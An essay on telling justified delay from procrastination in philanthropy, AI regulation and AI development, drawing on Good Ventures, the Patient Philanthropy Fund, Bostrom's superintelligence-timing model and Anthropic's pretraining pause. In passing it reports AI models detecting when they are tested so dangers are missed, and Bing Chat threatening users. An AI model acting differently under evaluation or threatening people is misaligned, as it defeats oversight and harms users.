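A person who blames each past delay on unusual circumstances can keep believing in her next plan. Ainslie explains why that belief is useful to her. Someone who wants to resist temptation can treat today's choice as a sign of what she will do in future. If she puts off working on the grant today, she will probably put it off next month too, so far more than one day's work is at stake. But she would rather put it off today and reliably work on it from tomorrow onwards. To believe she can, she needs an excuse that applies only to today.

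Ainslie gives the example of a parent who has forgotten that her son's piano recital is today. The recital is a credible reason to miss an evening's work because it won't come up often. If she also starts accepting her nieces' recitals as reasons, and then football matches, she can no longer expect to get the work done. People also regularly expect to be less busy in the future, though they have been wrong many times.

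This is a kind of motivated reasoning, in which what a person wants to be true affects how she judges the evidence. Ainslie supports his theory with thought experiments and some laboratory work, but he admits that the part about treating a choice as a test case is hard to check directly. In one experiment, students who made weekly choices were more likely to pick the larger, later reward if the researchers first suggested that their current choice might predict their later ones. Ainslie considers this result suggestive but not proof.

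If Ainslie is right, people who work on AI risk are unusually prone to this kind of delay, because the news keeps providing excuses that really are unique. A donor could have put off giving in November 2026 because of the midterm elections, then because of Anthropic's share listing, and in December because Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Each event might justify a pause, but after a year of such pauses she would have given nothing, despite having a truthful explanation for each one.

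Excuses also become easier to believe if nobody challenges them. Akerlof argues that people and organisations committed to a course of action discard information that contradicts it. For example, a foundation that has decided to wait may stop meeting applicants and then conclude that there is nothing good to fund.

### What the record of deferred giving can show

In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, MacAskill distinguishes donors who lose the will to give from donors who come to want something else. A donor who might end up spending the money on herself can largely avoid this by putting it in a donor-advised fund, which can pay out only to charities. He therefore considers weakness of will a minor reason to give now.

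The fund can't stop her from changing her mind about *which* charities deserve the money. MacAskill thinks she should generally trust her later values if they come from careful reflection and discussion. But if her income rises and she then decides that rich people have no strong duty to give, self-interest is a likelier explanation. People who leave the effective altruism movement might have changed their minds for either reason. They might also still be giving, while a member who stayed might have been meaning to start for ten years. A survey that counted departures would therefore not measure how many deferred gifts were never made, and it would probably miss many of the people who had left.

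Public promises are easier to track, but it is hard to tell whether they have been kept. Signers of the Giving Pledge promise to give away more than half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills, so a living signer who has given very little may be slow but hasn't broken the promise.

The result also depends on whether giving is measured against the signer's original fortune or against everything she has had to give. Suppose she starts with $10 billion, gives away 5 per cent of her fortune at the start of each year, and earns 8 per cent on the rest. After fifteen years she has given $9 billion, which is 90 per cent of her original fortune. But she still has $14.7 billion, so she has given only 38 per cent of the combined total. She is richer than when she promised to give most of her money away, even though she has given away nearly as much as she had then.

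Average payout rates for donor-advised funds can also hide inactive accounts. If ten accounts hold $1 million each, and one pays out everything while nine pay out nothing, the combined rate is 10 per cent. Counting inactive accounts would reveal the other nine, but not why they were inactive. One donor may be saving for a specific law, as she planned, while another hasn't opened her statements. *Procrastination and Impatience* notes that some economists use "delay" for postponement that a person plans and correctly foresees, and "procrastination" for postponement that results from false beliefs about what she will do. To tell the two apart, we would need to know what each donor had said she would do and by when, which payout statistics don't record.

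People's reactions to slow giving aren't much better as evidence. MacAskill observes that people who find it odd for an individual to save money for charity accept that foundations and universities keep their endowments and spend close to 5 per cent a year, the legal minimum for foundations. They would also find it fanatical to borrow money to give more today, though a strong case for giving now might justify it. This adds to his suspicion that people are biased towards whatever is customary.

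There may be good reasons to treat charities and foundations differently, since a charity usually raises money to do particular work and a foundation may exist to provide a steady income. But the suspicion is useful when applied to one's own plans. The best spending rate depends on returns, hazards and opportunities, and would rarely equal the rate the law requires. A foundation that spends 5 per cent every year, whatever happens, has probably not calculated that this does the most good.

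### Good Ventures

One long wait did end in heavy spending. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who helped found Coefficient Giving and who provide most of its money. In 2019, MacAskill estimated that the foundation had potential assets of $11 billion and granted over $200 million a year, or about 2 per cent of those assets. He wrote that it was trying to spend down its capital quickly but was still saving the large majority of it. Someone looking only at those figures might have concluded that most of the money would never be spent.

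By 2026, the couple had given away more than $5 billion. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said that they were approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace that would eventually use up their fortune. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the grantmaker directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50 per cent from the year before, including over $200 million from other donors. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that its spending on existential risk has grown even faster.

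| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, it committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Berger, its CEO, had warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year.

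"Later" did not become "never" for Good Ventures, but it is harder to say whether the money came at the right time. Tuna says the team spent the early years mostly building its capacity to give. Berger says that when they began funding AI safety in 2015, they were short of both talented people and a clear idea of what to do. Ord gave these reasons for waiting in 2014, and they were probably sound. Another $500 million would have been hard to spend well on a field with so few researchers.

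During the slow years, Good Ventures made small grants that helped the field grow, including $250,000 in 2019 for a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first MATS cohort had five fellows. The programme now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Berger chose this example because it succeeded, so it can't show what early grants achieved on average, but it does suggest that Good Ventures used the slow years partly to build capacity.

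The later delay is harder to justify. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, yet Coefficient Giving spent only $46 million on technical AI safety research in 2024. It spent $157 million in 2025, after what Berger calls a "slow start". He explains that better AI had made experimental safety work more tractable, and that by early 2025 a shortage of money and talent was holding the field back more than a lack of good ideas. That justifies some of the timing. But he also admits that people who expected powerful AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. For several years he had accepted that fast progress might continue, while on some level expecting that it would probably slow down. This delayed the money, but it looks more like an honest mistake than procrastination.

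Coefficient Giving now argues for hurrying because organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes money today worth more to them than money in two years. The same argument would have applied earlier. If it is right, more money in 2023 would have left the field with larger and more experienced organisations in 2025. But few groups may have been able to use the money well at the time, and there is no way to test whether it would have helped.

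Some of the delay came from the grantmaking process itself, and the hope of finding better opportunities later can't justify that part. Coefficient Giving has since shortened its investigations, removed steps that slowed decisions, and begun requiring only one person besides the main investigator to approve a typical grant. It recently approved $10 million for a new institute twelve days after the first conversation. The earlier checks may have prevented some bad grants, but the organisation has decided that many of those checks weren't worth the time they took.

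Tuna is most critical of a delay outside existential risk. Coefficient Giving identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it decided to wait for more data and research. Lead permanently damages children's brains, and Tuna says of the lost time that "those are years we can't get back". The data may well have improved the later grants, but children were harmed by lead exposure in the meantime.

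## When should governments and AI developers wait for more evidence?

Governments often delay a safety rule on a new technology until somebody has shown how large the danger is, much as Coefficient Giving waited for better data on lead poisoning. A company that holds back a dangerous product until it has better safeguards is also waiting, but its delay prevents exposure to the danger.

People can cite the need for more evidence to defend delaying either AI regulation or AI development. A minister may refuse to regulate AI until someone proves it dangerous, while a campaigner may oppose stronger AI until someone proves it safe, and both can sound equally cautious. Delaying regulation leaves people unprotected, so it is justified only if it leads to a much better rule. Delaying development is justified only if it leads to much better protection, because people meanwhile go without whatever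 good the technology would do.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If officials act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave the public exposed to serious risks. AI improves quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested, so testers may miss a dangerous ability before release.

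Their own assessment shows how quickly such evidence can become outdated. It covers research published before December 2025 and concludes that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. On 29 November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, which had provided the assessment's secretariat, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could soon advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read from the letter in Parliament, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

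Whether a government should wait depends heavily on how easily it can undo a rule. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real, in which case having no rule costs $20 billion a year. The rule costs industry $1 billion a year, and a study will settle the question in twelve months. Waiting for the study costs an expected

0.2 × (20 − 1) = $3.8 billion.

If officials act now, there is a 0.8 probability that the danger doesn't exist and they waste $1 billion, so the expected loss is 0.8 × $1 billion = $0.8 billion. They should therefore act now. But if the rule would stay in force for ten years whatever the study found, the expected loss would be $8 billion, and they should wait. If the study took three years, waiting would cost $11.4 billion, and they should act now even if the rule would last ten years.

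### The case for holding back a rule

An early rule can miss the danger it was meant to address. Some proposals cover only AI systems whose development used more than a set amount of computing power or money. Both are easy to measure but can be poor guides to how dangerous a system is, so the rule may burden harmless systems and overlook dangerous ones. It may also be hard to remove once companies have built their products around it. And it may delay useful products, such as a better tool for diagnosing cancer, without the patients who would have benefited ever knowing.

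*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who want strong evidence before governments act. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, he said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants to know how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems before anyone writes new rules. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from AGI is meaningless because there are no past cases. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence if a policy is "highly committal".

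Bommasani's position is the easiest to defend because it requires the most evidence where a mistake would be hardest to correct. The Princeton argument is a weaker reason to wait, because we can't assume a probability is low enough to ignore if nobody can estimate it. Waiting will also never produce past cases of human extinction for anyone to study.

### How demanding evidence can delay it

The companies that a rule would affect hold much of the evidence about AI. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. They also quote legal guidance warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault could later help an opponent in court. A government that won't make companies disclose risks until it has evidence of those risks could wait a very long time.

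Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule helps produce the missing evidence.

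They propose fifteen measures of this kind, including registering advanced systems with the government, reporting serious incidents, letting independent experts assess risks, and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had adopted nine in full by February 2025, and Britain had adopted one, a national institute for studying AI.

Pindyck similarly argued that investors can resolve some uncertainty only by starting the work. Casper and colleagues are a little too quick to call the cost of a registration rule "practically negligible". Large companies can handle paperwork more easily than small ones, and reports protect people only if officials read them. Even so, such a rule is cheap and fairly easy to repeal, so by the reasoning in the example above, a government should usually adopt it early.

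A good safety record can also mislead officials. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. The problem is worse for existential risk, because anyone looking at the record will find that humanity has survived so far, however large the danger has been.

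### What climate policy can teach

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether governments should cut carbon emissions immediately or wait. In a 1996 article in *Nature*, Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds argued that the world could stabilise carbon dioxide at a given level more cheaply by delaying most of the cuts. Old power stations would need replacing anyway, cleaner technology would get cheaper, and money not spent on early cuts could be invested. A year later, Minh Ha-Duong, Michael Grubb and Jean-Charles Hourcade replied in the same journal that energy systems change slowly and that nobody yet knew which level was safe. If the safe level turned out to be low, a late start would require very fast and expensive cuts.

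One side emphasised the sunk cost of acting and the other the lasting damage from not acting, both of which Pindyck later described as irreversible losses. The case for delay depended on developing the technology that would make later cuts cheap, so Wigley and his co-authors did not recommend doing nothing in the meantime. Their argument did not justify a government putting off both the cuts and the research.

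In 2020, William Lamb and colleagues catalogued twelve common arguments for delaying climate action and sorted them into four groups. Some arguments are that somebody else is responsible, such as another country that should go first. Others are that minor measures or hoped-for technology can take the place of serious cuts. A third group focuses on the costs of acting or the need for a perfect policy. The rest are that change is impossible or that it is already too late.

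Many of these arguments contain some truth, so recognising one doesn't refute it. For example, other countries do have to cut emissions too. But a minister who gives this as a reason to wait should be able to say what he would do if they did, and if he would still do nothing, he is rationalising his delay.

Casper and colleagues describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called demanding scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". That goes too far, since a regulator may also demand proof that a new medicine is safe, and that delay protects patients. A company with a motive to exaggerate uncertainty may still be right that the evidence is weak, but its motive is a reason to get the evidence from someone else.

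### Britain's wait for an international agreement

Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passes further legislation on AI (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). He hopes that the G20 will adopt a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. The compact would cover human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The government has no timetable for an AI bill, though in September a parliamentary committee called for comprehensive legislation.

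Governments have sound reasons to seek international agreement first. A strict British limit on training AI might move the training abroad, and companies would find one set of rules easier to follow than twenty. These reasons apply mainly to substantive rules rather than reporting requirements. Britain could act alone in requiring companies that sell AI there to report serious incidents, and the reports would give its negotiators better evidence.

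The summit is almost a year away, and according to the forecasts used earlier, powerful AI has a 6 to 29 per cent chance of arriving within a year. Burnham accepts that governments may have to introduce safeguards before the summit. He also said that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Britain may not be delaying AI rules only to wait for other countries. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. An international agreement wouldn't necessarily settle that. If ministers drafted a bill over the coming year, they could introduce it soon after the summit, or earlier if the talks failed, rather than having to wait for it to be drafted after the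 summit.

### When is it worth delaying the technology?

Some AI developers now want to slow down so that society's defenses can catch up. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). How long such a delay should last depends on what it achieves and what people lose by waiting.

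*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The patient might wait for a safer operation, but could die in the meantime. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and stop ageing. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it goes well. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent.

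People can also launch later, after more safety research. Let P be the chance that a launch today kills everyone, m₀ the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (2.5 per cent), and m₁ the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch (about 0.07 per cent). Bostrom's assumptions imply that waiting pays as long as

yearly fall in P + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − P).

The right-hand side is the chance of dying during the year multiplied by the chance that a launch would have gone well. It includes the small m₁ because people would have faced that risk even after a successful launch.

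Suppose P is 20 per cent and safety research halves it every year. The first year of waiting removes 10 percentage points of risk and costs about 2. The second removes 5 and again costs a little over 2. In the third year, the gain and the loss are almost equal, so the best moment to launch comes partway through it, after 2.6 years. Here are some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

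| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research makes no progress, people go on dying while the launch stays just as dangerous. A pause that doesn't make the launch safer should therefore end, though not necessarily in a launch. When Bostrom reduces the value of later years of life by 3 per cent a year, never launching is the best choice if the risk is 50 per cent and safety research makes no progress.

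### Whose lives count?

These results depend on Bostrom's decision to take a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He acknowledges that this leaves out future generations, and with them much of the usual concern about existential risk. Humanity would continue if the 8 billion people alive today died of old age, but a failed launch that killed them would also prevent later generations from existing.

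In a 2021 model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom summarises in a footnote, waiting is worthwhile as long as safety improves proportionally faster than the background risk of extinction. The relevant yearly loss is then the chance that humanity dies out for some other reason, which is far below 2.5 per cent. If that chance is 0.23 per cent, the average of the estimates Dickens collected, and a 20 per cent risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 21 years instead of 8 months. Even 21 years is probably too short, because the 0.23 per cent covers extinction from all causes, including AI.

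The case for an early launch is also weaker if superintelligence can't stop ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching would fall from 97 to 33 per cent. Bostrom also acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. When he allows for this kind of caution, the best delays are somewhat longer.

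The comparison with surgery is also weak because a patient can refuse an operation, and nobody else dies if it fails. A company that launches superintelligence takes the risk for everyone, including people who would much rather have 40 safe years than a chance of 1,400. We can't determine from average life expectancy whether the company is entitled to do that.

In many versions of the model, Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. During the pause, researchers could study the system they were worried about, which might teach them more than studying weaker ones. But the company would have to pause when its AI was most valuable, tempting to use and attractive to thieves. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

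### Doing safety research early

The length of a delay may matter less than when the safety research happens. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that uses 50 per cent of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5 per cent to research safety and 45 per cent to serve customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The danger grows as the AI becomes more capable, but each piece of safety knowledge reduces all future danger.

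For example, suppose the danger is 2 per cent a month and one discovery would cut it by a quarter, or about half a percentage point a month. The discovery removes about 7.5 points in total if it is made after three months, with 15 months remaining, but only about 3 points if it is made after twelve, with six remaining.

In Gan's main scenario, the company takes extra computing power for safety from its customers and concentrates the safety effort early on. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, but no new capability is delayed. Slowing capability research as well would improve the result by less than one percentage point. However, if a company spends more than about 64 per cent of its computing power on capability research, taking the extra power from that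 research sacrifices less than taking it from customers.

Gan describes these figures as a scenario built on judgments about risk, so they don't show how dangerous AI is. The argument for starting early also assumes that safety knowledge stays useful as AI changes. If a method for detecting deception works on this year's models but fails on next year's, finding it early helps much less. This is the problem Ord calls nearsightedness, and it is a reason to concentrate early work on methods likely to last.

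### Anthropic's six-week delay

On the day Burnham spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from making AI more capable to alignment and other projects.

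Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that delaying pretraining by six weeks puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic can keep improving its methods and existing models during the delay because its other research continues.

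The delay therefore does very little to slow AI, but it could still be worthwhile if it makes the next model safer. If 100 people spend those six weeks on safety, they do about twelve person-years of work. On Bostrom's figures, putting off the benefits of superintelligence by three days is as bad as a 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe. Even someone who accepts his case for speed should therefore approve of the delay if it reduces the risk by more than that. If the delay put off the benefits by the full six weeks, it would have to reduce the risk by about 1 in 350.

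Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. That result comes from the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so it isn't independent support for Lifland's estimates.

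Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down but calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland and Amodei therefore disagree about how far extra time would reduce the risk, and about whether other developers would use that time to catch up.

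Some readers of the announcement asked whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining another set of models and might have planned to spend its time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that companies needed to use the time from earlier slowdowns to set up serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing.

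Amodei says Anthropic delayed the training because its alignment and security fell short of the standard it now requires. Waiting six weeks won't by itself show that Anthropic has met that standard. If it still falls short in January but the work is progressing, the same reasoning supports a longer delay. If the work has stalled, more time alone won't help, and Anthropic will need a different approach before it trains the model.

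## Which tests tell justified waiting from procrastination?

If Anthropic extends its training delay in January, outsiders can ask what the first six weeks achieved, what more time would add, and what would have to be true before training starts. They could ask similar questions of a foundation that hasn't spent its money or a student who hasn't started work. Six tests cover most of what they would need to know. The set is a synthesis, but two of the tests draw directly on published work. One compares the gain from waiting with its cost, as models of option value and Dickens's rules for donors do. The other, the last in the table, is based on an idea from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006).

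| Test | Source | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The person can say what she expects to gain, how much and by when | Synthesis | Whether the wait is justified |
| The gain is larger than the cost of waiting for it | Published | Whether the wait is justified |
| She uses the interval to learn or build | Synthesis | Whether the wait is justified, if the gain depends on learning or building |
| An observable condition would end the wait | Synthesis | Both |
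| She kept past dates and conditions, or changed them because of evidence | Synthesis | Mainly whether her stated reason is the real one |
| Someone already spending would stop and save for the same reason | Adapted from Bostrom and Ord | Only whether her stated reason is the real one |

Someone can be sincere about their reason for waiting and still be wrong to wait. The foundation director who wrongly believed that nuclear risk groups had enough money could have passed the last three tests, because that belief was her real reason. But a donor who hates parting with money may fail all three and still be right to wait.

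### What will the wait deliver, and is it worth the cost?

Suppose a donor is holding $2 million for nuclear risk "until the field matures". When a colleague asks what she could fund in a mature field that she can't fund today, she has no answer. Another donor is waiting for the results of a trial of two methods for verifying warheads. She says they are due in March 2028 and should let her do about twice as much good. The second donor may be wrong, but a colleague can check each part of her claim.

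People who save for emergencies can't fairly be asked for the date when they will stop waiting, so they should estimate how often emergencies happen instead. In January 2025, the US government froze most of its foreign aid with very little warning, and money in reserve could suddenly do unusual good. Nobody could have expected a donor to name that month in advance, but she could have estimated how often such shocks happen and how much more good a dollar does in one.

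An estimate of the gain from waiting can be compared with the loss. A ministry might wait 18 months for software that spots 97 per cent of dangerous DNA orders because the current software spots only 92 per cent. If ten dangerous orders arrive each year, fifteen will go unscreened during the wait, and the current software would have caught about fourteen of them. The better software would catch only one more every two years, so it would need nearly 28 years to make up the loss, even if adopting the current software today ruled out ever replacing it.

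A donor whose fund's growth rate always exceeds the hazard rate can pass this comparison every year and never give. Anyone who wants to wait can also bias the comparison by assuming a low hazard rate or by overestimating what they will learn. For example, a fund choosing between two projects might expect a decisive trial when only weak evidence is coming.

### What happens during the wait?

A foundation says it is waiting to find out which methods of overseeing AI systems work. If it has funded no trials and its staff don't read the results of anyone else's, it will probably know little more next year than it does today.

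A donor who is waiting eight months for the results of someone else's trial of pandemic monitoring has nothing to do in the meantime. Her inactivity would be a sign of procrastination only if the benefit of waiting depended on something she had to do herself.

A ministry that runs three public consultations on the same rule is busy throughout, but if no response to the third could have changed the rule, the third consultation only delayed it.

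### What would end the wait, and what happened last time?

A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that ends the wait. A donor who is waiting for "the right political moment" to fund work on AI law has no trigger. She would have one if she planned to give as soon as a parliamentary committee scheduled hearings on a bill, or on 1 June 2028 if none had done so by then. If she really is waiting for hearings, she loses very little by writing this plan down, so refusing to do so suggests that she is waiting for some other reason. A trigger also makes her more likely to give eventually, which increases the expected value of waiting.

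People can pass this test dishonestly by choosing a condition that will never occur, such as complete agreement among forecasters. Even a condition chosen honestly can make someone wait too long. Suppose a donor has decided to fund pandemic prevention when the World Health Organization next declares an emergency. Then a dangerous virus escapes from a laboratory but infects nobody, and for three months legislators want expert advice on laboratory safety. If she still waits for a declaration, she misses a better opportunity than the one she was waiting for.

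Past dates are evidence about the present one. Suppose a colleague thinks a foundation's stated reason for waiting is as likely to be an excuse as to be real. If it is real, the foundation has a 30 per cent chance of missing any given date, and if it is an excuse, the chance is 80 per cent. After three missed dates in a row, the odds that the reason is an excuse are

(0.8/0.3)³ ≈ 19 to 1.

But people who intend to finish also run late. Only about 30 per cent of Buehler's thesis students finished by the date they thought most likely, so perhaps a sincere foundation would miss 70 per cent of its dates. After three misses, the odds that a foundation is making excuses are then only (0.8/0.7)³, or about 1.5 to 1. A habitual optimist can therefore seem to be making excuses when she isn't.

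The reasons for changing a planned date reveal more than the number of changes. A donor who planned in 2022 to give in 2035, then moved the date to 2027 because forecasts of powerful AI moved earlier, was responding to evidence. Another donor, whose every revision over ten years has been a postponement, could have predicted the next one. She should have set a later date at the start and asked whether the longer wait was still worth it.

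### Would the reason survive reversal?

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing state of affairs. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of those with a reliable supply preferred to keep it, and 6 per cent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those other customers, 58 per cent preferred to keep their own service, and 6 per cent wanted the more reliable one.

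Bostrom and Ord wanted to know whether a similar bias explains opposition to medical enhancement of human intelligence. Their reversal test works like this:

1. Somebody thinks that raising a quantity, such as average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask her whether lowering it would be good.
3. If she thinks that would be bad too, she needs to explain why the present level is better than those on either side of it.
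4. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is that most quantities can take many values, and only a few of those are better than the values just above and below them. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few.

For a foundation, the quantity could be the share of its money it spends each year. Trustees who spend 2 per cent and think 8 per cent would be too fast can ask whether 0.5 per cent would be better. If they also reject that, they need a reason for staying near 2 per cent. They might have one, since the formula for spending under diminishing returns can give that rate. If their only reason is that they have always spent 2 per cent, they fail the test.

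Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often defend the status quo. Americans might agree that metric units are better but think switching would cost too much, or people might avoid a change because its possible harms are larger than its possible benefits. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord missed another way to meet the burden of proof, and that their reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

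We can also test a reason for waiting by reversing the starting point. Suppose a donor has held back $1 million a year from AI safety groups because, she says, they can't use more money well. If she had been giving them the million all along, she should stop and save it for the same reason. If that idea would appall her, her doubts about the groups probably aren't why she is holding the money back.

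This version is closer to what Bostrom and Ord call the double reversal test. In their example, poison in the water slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and doctors offset the damage with a permanent treatment. Years later the poison disappears, which will leave people cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this, which suggests the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

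Trustees can try the same test on a field that receives $10 million a year, if they think it should get neither more nor less. They imagine that a funder withdraws $2 million a year, that they replace it, and that the funder returns some years later. If they would keep giving after the funder returned, they seem to prefer $12 million a year to $10 million. Why, then, didn't they add $2 million in the first place?

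They may have a good answer, and reversal most often misleads in cases like this. By the time the old funder returns, laboratories will have hired people and signed leases because they were counting on the trustees' money. Stopping would waste some of that work, whereas never starting would not, so a reason that justifies holding back a new grant may not justify ending an old one. It would be fairer to ask the donor with $1 million whether she would renew a grant that had just run out. Even then, someone can pass by being consistently wrong, as a miser who would cancel every grant would be.

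### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund in November 2021 with $1 million from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Inside Philanthropy. The fund held $3,249,320 in November 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page. It makes one small grant a year, for less than 1 per cent of its money, and holds the rest for an exceptional occasion. It gave $2,000 in both 2022 and 2023, $2,600 in 2024, and $5,393 in September 2025, which went to METR for its work on measuring what AI systems can do. Founders Pledge calls 2025 a "quiet year" and says that such years are what safeguarding the long-term future looks like.

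The fund has a reasonable case for existing. Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) argues that money grows, that later donors will know more, and that some threats appear so quickly that only donors with money in hand can respond. It acknowledges that experts expect advanced AI sooner than they did in 2021, and advises donors worried about this to hedge by also supporting work that needs money today. Founders Pledge also runs the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund for that purpose. The patient fund is small, too. Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend over 300 times as much on AI this year, so the world loses little direct work while the fund waits.

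*Investing to give*, the 2020 Founders Pledge report that led to the fund, estimates the gain from waiting. In its model, a donor can either give away $1 million now or invest it for ten years first. The model multiplies three factors: how much the money grows, how likely it is to reach good projects after ten years, and how much better the projects are by then. On average, investing does nine times as much good in the model as giving now. But the 90 per cent range runs from a tenth as much to nearly forty times as much, and there is a 30 per cent chance that giving now would do more good. The high average comes mainly from experts' guesses about how much donors will learn. The model leaves out grants that attract more money or people to the cause, an omission that one commenter called the main reason to doubt the case for investing.

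The ninefold gain is for ten years, whereas the fund's occasion for spending "may be decades away", as Founders Pledge puts it. Suppose that the estimate is otherwise right, but that money loses its use if powerful AI arrives first. The middle column below shows what remains of the ninefold gain. The last column treats the fund as an emergency reserve. It assumes a 10 per cent chance of an emergency each year and a return of 7 per cent, the rate that Founders Pledge uses. If g is 1.07 times the chance of getting through a year without powerful AI, and a dollar does m times as much good in an emergency as today, the reserve is worth

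0.1 × m × g/(1 − 0.9g)

compared with 1 for giving now.

| Even odds of powerful AI by | Good done by investing for ten years, compared with giving now | How much more good a dollar must do in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 2038 | 5 times | No more than today |
| 2033 | 3.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 2028 | 0.3 times | 4.2 times |

With the later dates, the fund easily passes the test on its own figures. With the earliest, it passes only if there are emergencies in which a dollar does more than four times as much good as it does today. Those may well happen, but Founders Pledge doesn't estimate how often. The calculation also understates the value of a fund that covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, since some of its money would still be useful if AI arrived and went well.

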